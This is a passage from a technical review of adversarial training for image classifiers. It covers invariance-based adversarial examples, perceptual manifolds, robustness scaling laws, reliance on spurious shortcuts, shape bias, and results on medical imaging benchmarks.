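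Robust training can also cause errors within the permitted range, because the objective requires the network to keep its answer the same even when a perturbation changes the true label.

### Small changes that alter the true label

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No attack can change its answer, but the answer is wrong for every image of another class. They also describe a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, whichever is closer, so most small changes to an image have no effect on its answer. But two images can become identical after this step even though a person may see a one in the first and a four in the second.

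An invariance-based adversarial example is an image whose true class has changed while the model's answer has not. The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which showed that ordinary networks have the problem too. The researchers built a network that can run backwards, from output to image. Its output contains 1,000 class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the classification. They combined the scores of one ImageNet photograph with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. The researchers attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using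 all the evidence for it.

Those images could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a limit. If 𝒪(*x*) is the label that people give to an image *x*, and the classifier *f* labels *x* correctly, then *x*\* is an invariance-based adversarial example when

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

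People must also still recognise some class in *x*\*, so reducing a digit to static doesn't count.

Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that gives *x* a different true label. If the training ε is larger than this, the network is trained to give a wrong answer for some altered images. If it is smaller, a meaningless change slightly larger than ε may still cause an error. Often no choice of ε avoids both problems, because a norm does not measure meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then found that random noise with the same Euclidean length as that change was imperceptible when added to the original. They also proved that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

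Erasing the faint haze of an early pneumonia changes an X-ray by only two or three grey levels, but a radiologist would then call it healthy. Training with ε = 4/255, which covers changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, penalises the network for changing its diagnosis.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They altered the test digit to resemble that image as closely as the limit on changes allowed. The attack used no information about any network.

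Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels for an image agreed on a digit other than the original. The last two columns of the table show how often each network gave the same new label as people when an attack succeeded. The researchers had trained the robust network with ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

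| Permitted change | Images that people relabelled | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| A few pixels (26 on average) by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |

The first row is the fairest test of the robust network, because it stays within the network's threat model. It uses a few dozen images at most, but other results are consistent with it. In a series of networks trained with ε from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as ε rose. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

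Another network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered by that amount, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People relabelled 88% of them, and the network agreed with people on 12% of the 50. The proof is correct, but accuracy in it means returning the original label, whatever the altered digit looks like.

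A change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, far more than the 4 or 8 usual for photographs. The experiment therefore shows what happens when ε is too large for the task, but not how often ε is too large for photographs or X-rays.

### Features that are too robust

A network that ignores real changes to a digit can still score well on the test set, so MNIST must contain predictive patterns that persist when the digit itself changes. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than medium grey. In MNIST, this count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an eight, even though the two should have little to do with each other. The count remains predictive after changes of 0.4.

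They explain the problem with a toy model in which the true label is +1 or −1. One feature always equals half the label, and people use only that feature to decide the label. A second feature is either +1 or −1. Its sign matches the label 50.5% of the time in the world at large but about 95% of the time in the collected data, because people who assemble datasets tend to leave out odd cases.

Suppose a classifier can use either of two features, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.6. The first feature has size 0.5, so the attacker can reverse it. A classifier that uses this feature has nearly perfect accuracy on clean data but zero accuracy under attack. The second feature is too large to reverse, and a classifier that uses it is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Adversarial training therefore favours the second feature, although a classifier that uses it would do no better than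 chance outside the collected data.

Developers who know which patterns should not matter can vary them during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits as part of the attack used in training, and the networks then agreed with people more often. Networks trained with a large ε still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues looked far beyond the neighbourhood of the training images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with a probability above 0.9:

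$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To draw a sample, they start from an image of random pixel values and follow the gradient until the probability of the class passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times for each class and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ<sub>j</sub> of the samples along their principal directions, which are at right angles to one another:

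$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If samples vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1. The ratio therefore counts directions but gives less weight to those in which the samples barely vary.

On CIFAR-10, the images that an ordinary network assigned to each class had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072, while the photographs in each class had about 10. Salvatore and colleagues think this difference explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a toy model where the set is flat and has *d* of the *D* dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set is at least (*D* − *d*)/6. This lower bound is about 510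 for *d* = 10 and 2 for *d* = 3,060.

The pattern held across 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had fewer effective dimensions and lay farther from random images. The most robust still had about 250, and most of their samples looked like noise. The exceptions came from the classes with the fewest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the horse (140 dimensions), dog (133) and deer (80) samples were recognisable. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had at least 1,397 dimensions in every class and produced nothing recognisable. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528. Samples from the most robust ImageNet networks showed textures and parts of objects.

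This is direct evidence that robust networks confidently give ordinary labels to images that mean nothing to people. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) had found such images by the same kind of search and proposed that, for a robust model, the search should either leave noise with low confidence or turn it into something that looks like the class. Even the best networks meet this standard for only a few classes.

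### Does a lower dimension mean more meaningful features?

The dimension depends partly on where the search starts. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. An ordinary network confidently labels noise "dog" after changes so small that its samples are still essentially the starting noise. The figure therefore shows that nearly every noise image is close to one the network confidently labels "dog", which is a serious failure, but it reveals little about the shape of the whole set of "dog" images. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs but compared only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them.

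The 10 dimensions on the human side of the comparison come from a different procedure and describe only photographs in a dataset. People would also recognise a dog in a sketch or through heavy static, and nobody has sampled everything that people would confidently call a dog.

The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. They typically assign 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found this lower confidence in a variety of adversarially trained models, even on unaltered images. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore excludes most real photographs of the class, and the search has to produce an image with more evidence for the class than a typical photograph contains.

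A network's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a raw score 3 points higher for one class than for the other, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. Halving all the network's scores lowers that probability to 82%. Every image keeps its label and robust accuracy stays the same, but this image falls below the confidence threshold and leaves the manifold. Part of the link between robustness and dimension could therefore come from differences in confidence. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on real photographs would test that.

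An attacker also doesn't have to move an image all the way to the manifold. Under the usual limit of 8/255, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3. For the networks with the fewest dimensions, the average squared distance from noise to the manifold was about 600, and photographs were only slightly closer. Yet attacks within the limit fool the most robust networks on more than a quarter of test images, because an attack succeeds once the wrong class scores higher than the right one, even if it scores below 90%.

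The 18 networks also differ in design and training data, so the correlation does not show that reducing the dimension makes a network robust. Training a network to lower the dimension of its manifolds would be a better test. Two of the searches failed, for dogs in one robust network and for horses in the CIFAR-10 leader. Both classes had low dimensions in other robust networks, so the averages may leave out some of the lowest values.

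Even a causal link between dimension and robustness would not make the remaining features meaningful. For example, if a network labelled only one pattern of static "dog", at any brightness, its "dog" manifold would be one-dimensional but contain no images of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples and in real photographs, and the overlap was barely above chance even for the most robust networks. The samples did become more like photographs in their balance of coarse and fine detail.

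Other evidence is mixed. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* found that images which robust networks treat as equivalent to a photograph are on average more interpretable than those from ordinary networks. But the study measured interpretability by how well other networks recognised the images, and robust networks recognised them better than ordinary ones did. Across 144 models, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak overall correlation between measures of similarity to human vision and robustness to AutoAttack.

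### Does scale close the gap?

In 2024 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, and larger networks and more data seemed a natural remedy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far they could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, their fitted formula reduces to

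$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}}+E,$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *M* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *E* remains.

They used the fit to help choose a more efficient balance of network size and data, and the resulting network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, still leads RobustBench. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best network.

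To measure human performance, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. They were right about 64% of the time. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The match may be a coincidence, since one figure is a long extrapolation and the other comes from three people's answers. The attacks targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. People also got some of these images wrong before the attack, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

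Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few labellers, who included GPT-4 as well as people, could identify the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. So a perturbation of 8/255 is enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 photographs. To reach perfect robust accuracy, a network would have to keep the original label even when people no longer see that class, which is the error that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

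*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher score, 76.63%, without adversarial training, but its network's output is partly random. The attack was a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs, so the score isn't directly comparable.

Larger ordinary models do resist visible changes to images, such as altered colours, overlaid shapes, new backgrounds and artistic renderings. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested these changes on 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They did not search for the worst small change to each image. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each model got wrong after the change.

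That share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But larger models usually have more data, and once the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the share by only 0.5 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images after training on 142 million carefully selected ones. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

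Six people also labelled images covered by a grid of coloured shapes, choosing from ten classes. There were 25 images at each opacity, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 255. The fine-tuned network had seen a similar grid with different shapes during training.

| | No shapes | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
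| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on shapes | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people outperformed every model, but their figures support this only at the highest opacity. At an opacity of 64, the fine-tuned network and DINOv2-B both scored higher than people, but only by a handful of answers. They did not compare people with DINOv2-G. In a harder test with 1,000 classes, the same grid at the highest opacity fooled DINOv2-G on 18.3% of images and DINOv2-B on 60.2%, so DINOv2-G might well have matched people.

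None of this protects a large model against small, targeted changes. Salvatore and colleagues also sampled CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. Its samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and had about as many effective dimensions as its samples for a string of random letters. The threshold was again very strict, at twice the score CLIP typically gives a real photograph for a short caption.

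The fine-tuned ResNet-50 made three passes through training images, half of which carried a single grid of shapes. It then handled other shapes, sizes and opacities, but did worse when the shapes had colours missing from its training.

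## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Adversarial training should make a network stop using faint shortcuts, such as a trace of one scanner's noise, but it doesn't remove shortcuts as visible as a hospital's marker or the background of a photograph. Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a network can learn to treat grass as evidence for "cow", and an attacker would have to change thousands of pixels by dozens of grey levels to turn a meadow into a beach. Adversarial training even makes networks rely more on some visible shortcuts, because a classifier that uses two features can be harder to attack than one that uses only one.

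### Spreading the weight over two features

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label in every training example. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and returns the score's sign. With weights (1, 0) it uses only the core feature, and with weights (0.5, 0.5) it uses both equally. The score equals the label in both cases, so the two classifiers do equally well on unaltered training data.

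They differ under attack. The table shows how far an attacker with a limit of ε can push the score towards the wrong label. The limit applies to the Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2), the largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞), or the sum of the sizes of the changes to all features (ℓ1).

| Weights on core and spurious feature | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε | ε |
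| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on one feature of the second classifier, but that feature has only half the weight. An ℓ2 attacker does best by changing each feature by 0.71ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks therefore favours the classifier that uses the shortcut. At a hospital where the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed, the two features cancel, the score is zero, and the classifier does no better than chance.

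Under ℓ∞, the relative size of the features determines which one the model uses. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, taking the values +3 and −3, a weight of one third produces the same score, and an attacker can shift that score by only ε/3. Adversarial training would then use the shortcut alone. A white marker beside a faint haze in the lung is an example of this case. If the spurious feature is half the size of the core one, it needs a weight of 2, which doubles the possible shift to 2ε, so training would use only the core feature. Under ℓ2, even the half-sized shortcut gets some weight, because weights of 0.8 on the core feature and 0.4 on the shortcut reduce the possible shift from ε to 0.89ε.

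### The theorem behind the example

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the true output depends only on the core ones, plus some noise. An attack raises the absolute error of a prediction by exactly ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>, where θ is the list of weights and the norm *q* satisfies 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1 for an attack limited in the norm *p*. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging over the data gives an adversarial loss of

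$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 ,$$

where σ<sub>θ</sub>² is the mean squared error without an attack. Ordinary training minimises only the first term, so it puts no weight on the spurious features. The other two terms reward a smaller ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>, and the model can achieve that by moving some weight to spurious features, at a small cost in clean error.

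To see what the theorem's formula implies, Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss for an example with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with ε. In larger ℓ1 examples, this share levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious, so with four core features out of ten it would reach 60%. Under ℓ∞, the model used the spurious features only after the researchers scaled them up. When they then disturbed the correlations in the test data, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

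The analysis treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This assumption holds for a background or a marker but not, for example, for a colour cast over the whole image.

### Tests on 20 robust networks

The same researchers tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with ε from 0.25 to 5, and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

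The researchers first tested robust and ordinary networks on two sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. ObjectNet contains household objects that people photographed in their own homes, in unusual places and positions. Because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the unfamiliar images by its ImageNet accuracy. For ImageNet-C the ratio was roughly the same for robust and ordinary networks, while for ObjectNet it was lower for robust ones. The researchers attribute this difference to ObjectNet breaking the usual correlations between objects and backgrounds. That is plausible, but ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles, and a network could fail on those without using the background.

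More direct tests altered one part of the image at a time. On RIVAL10, a data set with outlines of the objects, the researchers added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with a larger ε were less sensitive to the object relative to the background, under both norms. A similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed this only for ℓ2 training. The researchers suggest that with so many classes, a smaller change can make one class's background resemble another's, so backgrounds are less robust as shortcuts.

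ImageNet-9 groups photographs into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, from a random class. The background gap is the drop in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same design, but only five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

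Waterbirds is a data set of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the bird matches its background. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these images. They compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary networks.

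These results are strong evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds. Under ℓ∞ training, five or six networks out of ten showed this increase, which is close to what chance would produce. Some wider ResNets trained under ℓ∞ seemed to rely on backgrounds less than their ordinary counterparts, which the researchers say their theory does not explain.

Shortcuts can also raise a network's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attack. In one experiment, researchers made most CIFAR-10 images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener by adding 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, to one colour channel. They trained ResNet-18s on these images with standard training and attacked them on test images with the same tints. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the higher the robust accuracy, which rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy.

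The 2022 study used networks from an older public collection, so it provides little evidence about the larger models that now lead RobustBench. There are few newer tests. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained network grouped images mainly by the scene around the object, as an ordinary network did. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), later work that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues found that a model's training data affected its reliance on such cues more than its training method did.

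### When ℓ∞ perturbations lower shortcut reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed ℓ∞ results. In its model, each class forms a Gaussian cloud along a core feature and a spurious one. The core feature always follows the label, but the clouds overlap, so even an ordinary classifier benefits from using the shortcut. In the 2022 regression model, by contrast, ordinary training ignored the shortcut, so adversarial training could only increase reliance on it.

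The researchers replace adversarial training with two stages. They train a linear classifier on unaltered data, then move every training example one step in the direction that most harms this classifier and train a second classifier on the result. They compare the two classifiers on test data in which the shortcut carries no information. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier does better when the shortcut is only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is strong, it does better if the core feature separates the classes more easily than the shortcut does, and worse if the shortcut separates them more easily. With ℓ2 perturbations, the researchers found no consistent gains.

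A rough calculation reproduces this pattern. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 reduces every feature's average signal by 0.1, so the weaker signal shrinks by a larger proportion. The core signal is 1 in the first two rows.

| Case | Core signal | Average shortcut signal | Feature that loses the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut of size 1, right 60% of the time | 1 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | Shortcut |
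| Shortcut of size 3, right 95% of the time | 1 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 2.6 | Core |
| Core feature of size 3, shortcut of size 1, right 95% of the time | 3 → 2.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | Shortcut |

An ℓ2 attack concentrates on whichever feature has the larger weight, so it does not single out the weaker signal in this way.

For pneumonia, this suggests that ℓ∞ training might reduce reliance on a marker if the disease is obvious on most images, and increase it if the disease is faint. But the theory is much simpler than a real classifier. Its features are given in advance, whereas adversarial training changes which features a deep network learns. The attack in the two-stage version takes a single step against a fixed classifier and never adapts to the new one. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they attacked at every training step, but again with a linear classifier on synthetic data with two features.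 They didn't test images because nobody knows how to measure how separable the core and spurious features of real images are. The main calculation also uses an ε of 0.01 for features of size 0.5 to 3, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its practical size.

### Shape and texture

Researchers have also studied whether robust networks recognise objects by their shape, as people mostly do, or by their texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the standard test for convolutional networks (CNNs), the family that includes ResNets. The test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

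Adversarial training has a large effect on the results of this test. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and robust versions of three networks. The robust versions, trained under ℓ2 with ε = 3, classified by shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the ordinary versions. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) examined the shift in more architectures, including transformers, and under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

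Chen and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time from images that both the ordinary and robust versions of a network had classified correctly. When they cut the images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.0% correctly and the robust one 34.5%. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the ordinary network scored 4.0% and the robust one 22.3%. Yet many individual neurons in the robust networks had switched from detecting objects to detecting simpler patterns, such as textures and colours, rather than shapes.

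The cue-conflict score depends heavily on how researchers make the images. The texture usually covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 21% of the time, but the same model chose it 88% of the time when researchers masked the texture outside the object and shrank the object to half its size.

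In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after texture was smoothed away, but only 28% after a grid of 36 small squares was shuffled, which breaks up the parts of an object. People kept 98% and 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% after the shuffle. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for those trained on greyscale chest X-rays. The comparison with people did not include adversarially trained networks.

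Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, did include them. They showed that people could identify only 42% of the textures and 78% of the shapes in the cue-conflict images. They then built a set of 6,000 images that each show either a shape or a texture, and people identified 87% of these textures and 99% of these shapes. A network's score on each kind of image is the average of one divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so an image earns it 1 if it ranks that class first and 0.5 if second.

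| ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Score on shapes alone | Score on textures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.51 |

When shape and texture conflicted, the robust network classified images by shape far more often than the ordinary network did, but it was worse at recognising shapes on their own. Across 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the cue-conflict test showed a clear shift towards shape, while the new test showed no significant shift (*p* = 0.489).

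The new test does not settle the matter. Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training should not affect the balance between shape and texture, and counted the lack of a shift as a sign that their test works. Their scores also include the general loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues excluded by using only images that both networks classified correctly. Both sets of results fit a network that has lost much of its ability to use texture and gained little or no ability to use shape. Losing texture would raise the network's shape bias, and would agree with earlier evidence that adversarial training mostly removes features.

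Shape bias is a poor measure of shortcut reliance. A letter printed on an X-ray can be a shortcut even though it has a clear shape, and the texture of a tissue sample may be what a pathologist looks for.

### Group-balanced training and background swapping

Methods aimed directly at shortcuts work much better, provided that developers know what the shortcut is. Group-balanced methods sort the training images by label and shortcut. Waterbirds has four such groups: 3,498 land birds on land, 184 land birds on water, 56 water birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever group *g* is doing worst:

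$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\big].$$

This method has the same form as adversarial training, but the worst case is a group of real images instead of a small perturbation. Another method, DFR, trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

Both methods need some images in which the shortcut fails. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create such images instead. They mark the bird in 287 training images, using a coarse grid of squares, and train a small network to find the birds in the rest. A second network fills in the background where the birds were cut out. The method then pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds to train the final classifier. A 2021 method by Chang and colleagues also alters objects and backgrounds,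 but it needs an exact outline of the object in every training image.

The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups, with and without the 240 mismatched images in the training set. All the methods start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs.

| Method | With mismatched images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
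| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

DFR works well with a few hundred mismatched images, but without them it does worse than ordinary training. A hospital that images all its sickest patients on one scanner might have no mismatched images.

Background swapping does not need realistic backgrounds. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour lowered performance by only a few points. Failing to cut out the whole bird did much more harm, because the missed parts stayed in the background. The method also works only if the shortcut lies outside the object. It could replace a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but it would leave a scanner's noise pattern in the lungs.

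Large general-purpose models have the same weakness. CLIP, without training on Waterbirds, scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, which takes written instructions along with images, reached 70.6% when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and scored significantly lower without that instruction.

### Generative classifiers

For many medical data sets, nobody has a full list of the shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested an approach that doesn't require one. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, *p*(*x* | *y*), and then applies Bayes' rule:

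$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, the model adds noise to it, then tries to remove that noise using each possible label in turn. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label that gives the smallest average error.

Once an ordinary classifier can label most training images from the background, it has little left to learn from them. A generative classifier has to account for the bird as well as the water, so it keeps learning from the same images. The table compares the two kinds of classifier on images where the shortcuts fail. The researchers trained every model from scratch, so ordinary training does much worse on Waterbirds here than in the previous table.

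| Test | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs of faces), worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region in later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides), new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The Camelyon result matters most for medicine, because the training slides came from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth. The generative classifier was more accurate on the fourth hospital's slides and also on slides from the original three, where it scored 98.3% against 95.2%. DFR did no better than ordinary training on Camelyon, but here it had no information about shortcuts and could only balance the labels.

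The diffusion models had about 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, but size alone probably does not explain the results. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. In a test on online comments, the generative approach raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% with the same architecture and number of weights, though overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues also found conditions in which generative classifiers do worse. In a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut as long as the core feature varied little within each class. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one, both on familiar data and on data where the shortcut failed. A disease that looks very different from one patient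 to the next could cause the same problem. Li and colleagues also say that diffusion-based classifiers require too much computation to be practical, since each image takes many passes through the network for every possible label.

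## What has adversarial training done for medical image models?

Adversarial training protects medical image networks against small attacks but usually reduces their accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, as it does with photographs. Radiologists also find the resulting saliency maps more meaningful. Few researchers have checked whether the networks rely less on shortcuts, and in one study of chest X-rays, robust networks' heat maps still highlighted text printed on the image.

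### Unaltered, corrupted and attacked images

Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks cover tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task, they trained one network of each kind, with ε = 4/255 for the adversarial one. They tested the networks on unaltered images, on images attacked with AutoAttack, and on MedMNIST-C, a copy of the test images with artificial damage such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression.

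The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the tasks. PathMNIST had the largest loss on unaltered images, and OctMNIST had the largest gain on corrupted ones.

| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary training | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, ordinary training | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
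| Under AutoAttack | 0% | 57.45% | 0% | 59.00% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. The lost accuracy had come from real information, since a third network, trained only on non-robust features using images that look mislabelled, scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, this third network came within about two points of the adversarially trained one, which scored 83.68%, although the two were meant to use opposite kinds of evidence. The third network's training images had random target labels, however, so some visible features may have leaked into its training data, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

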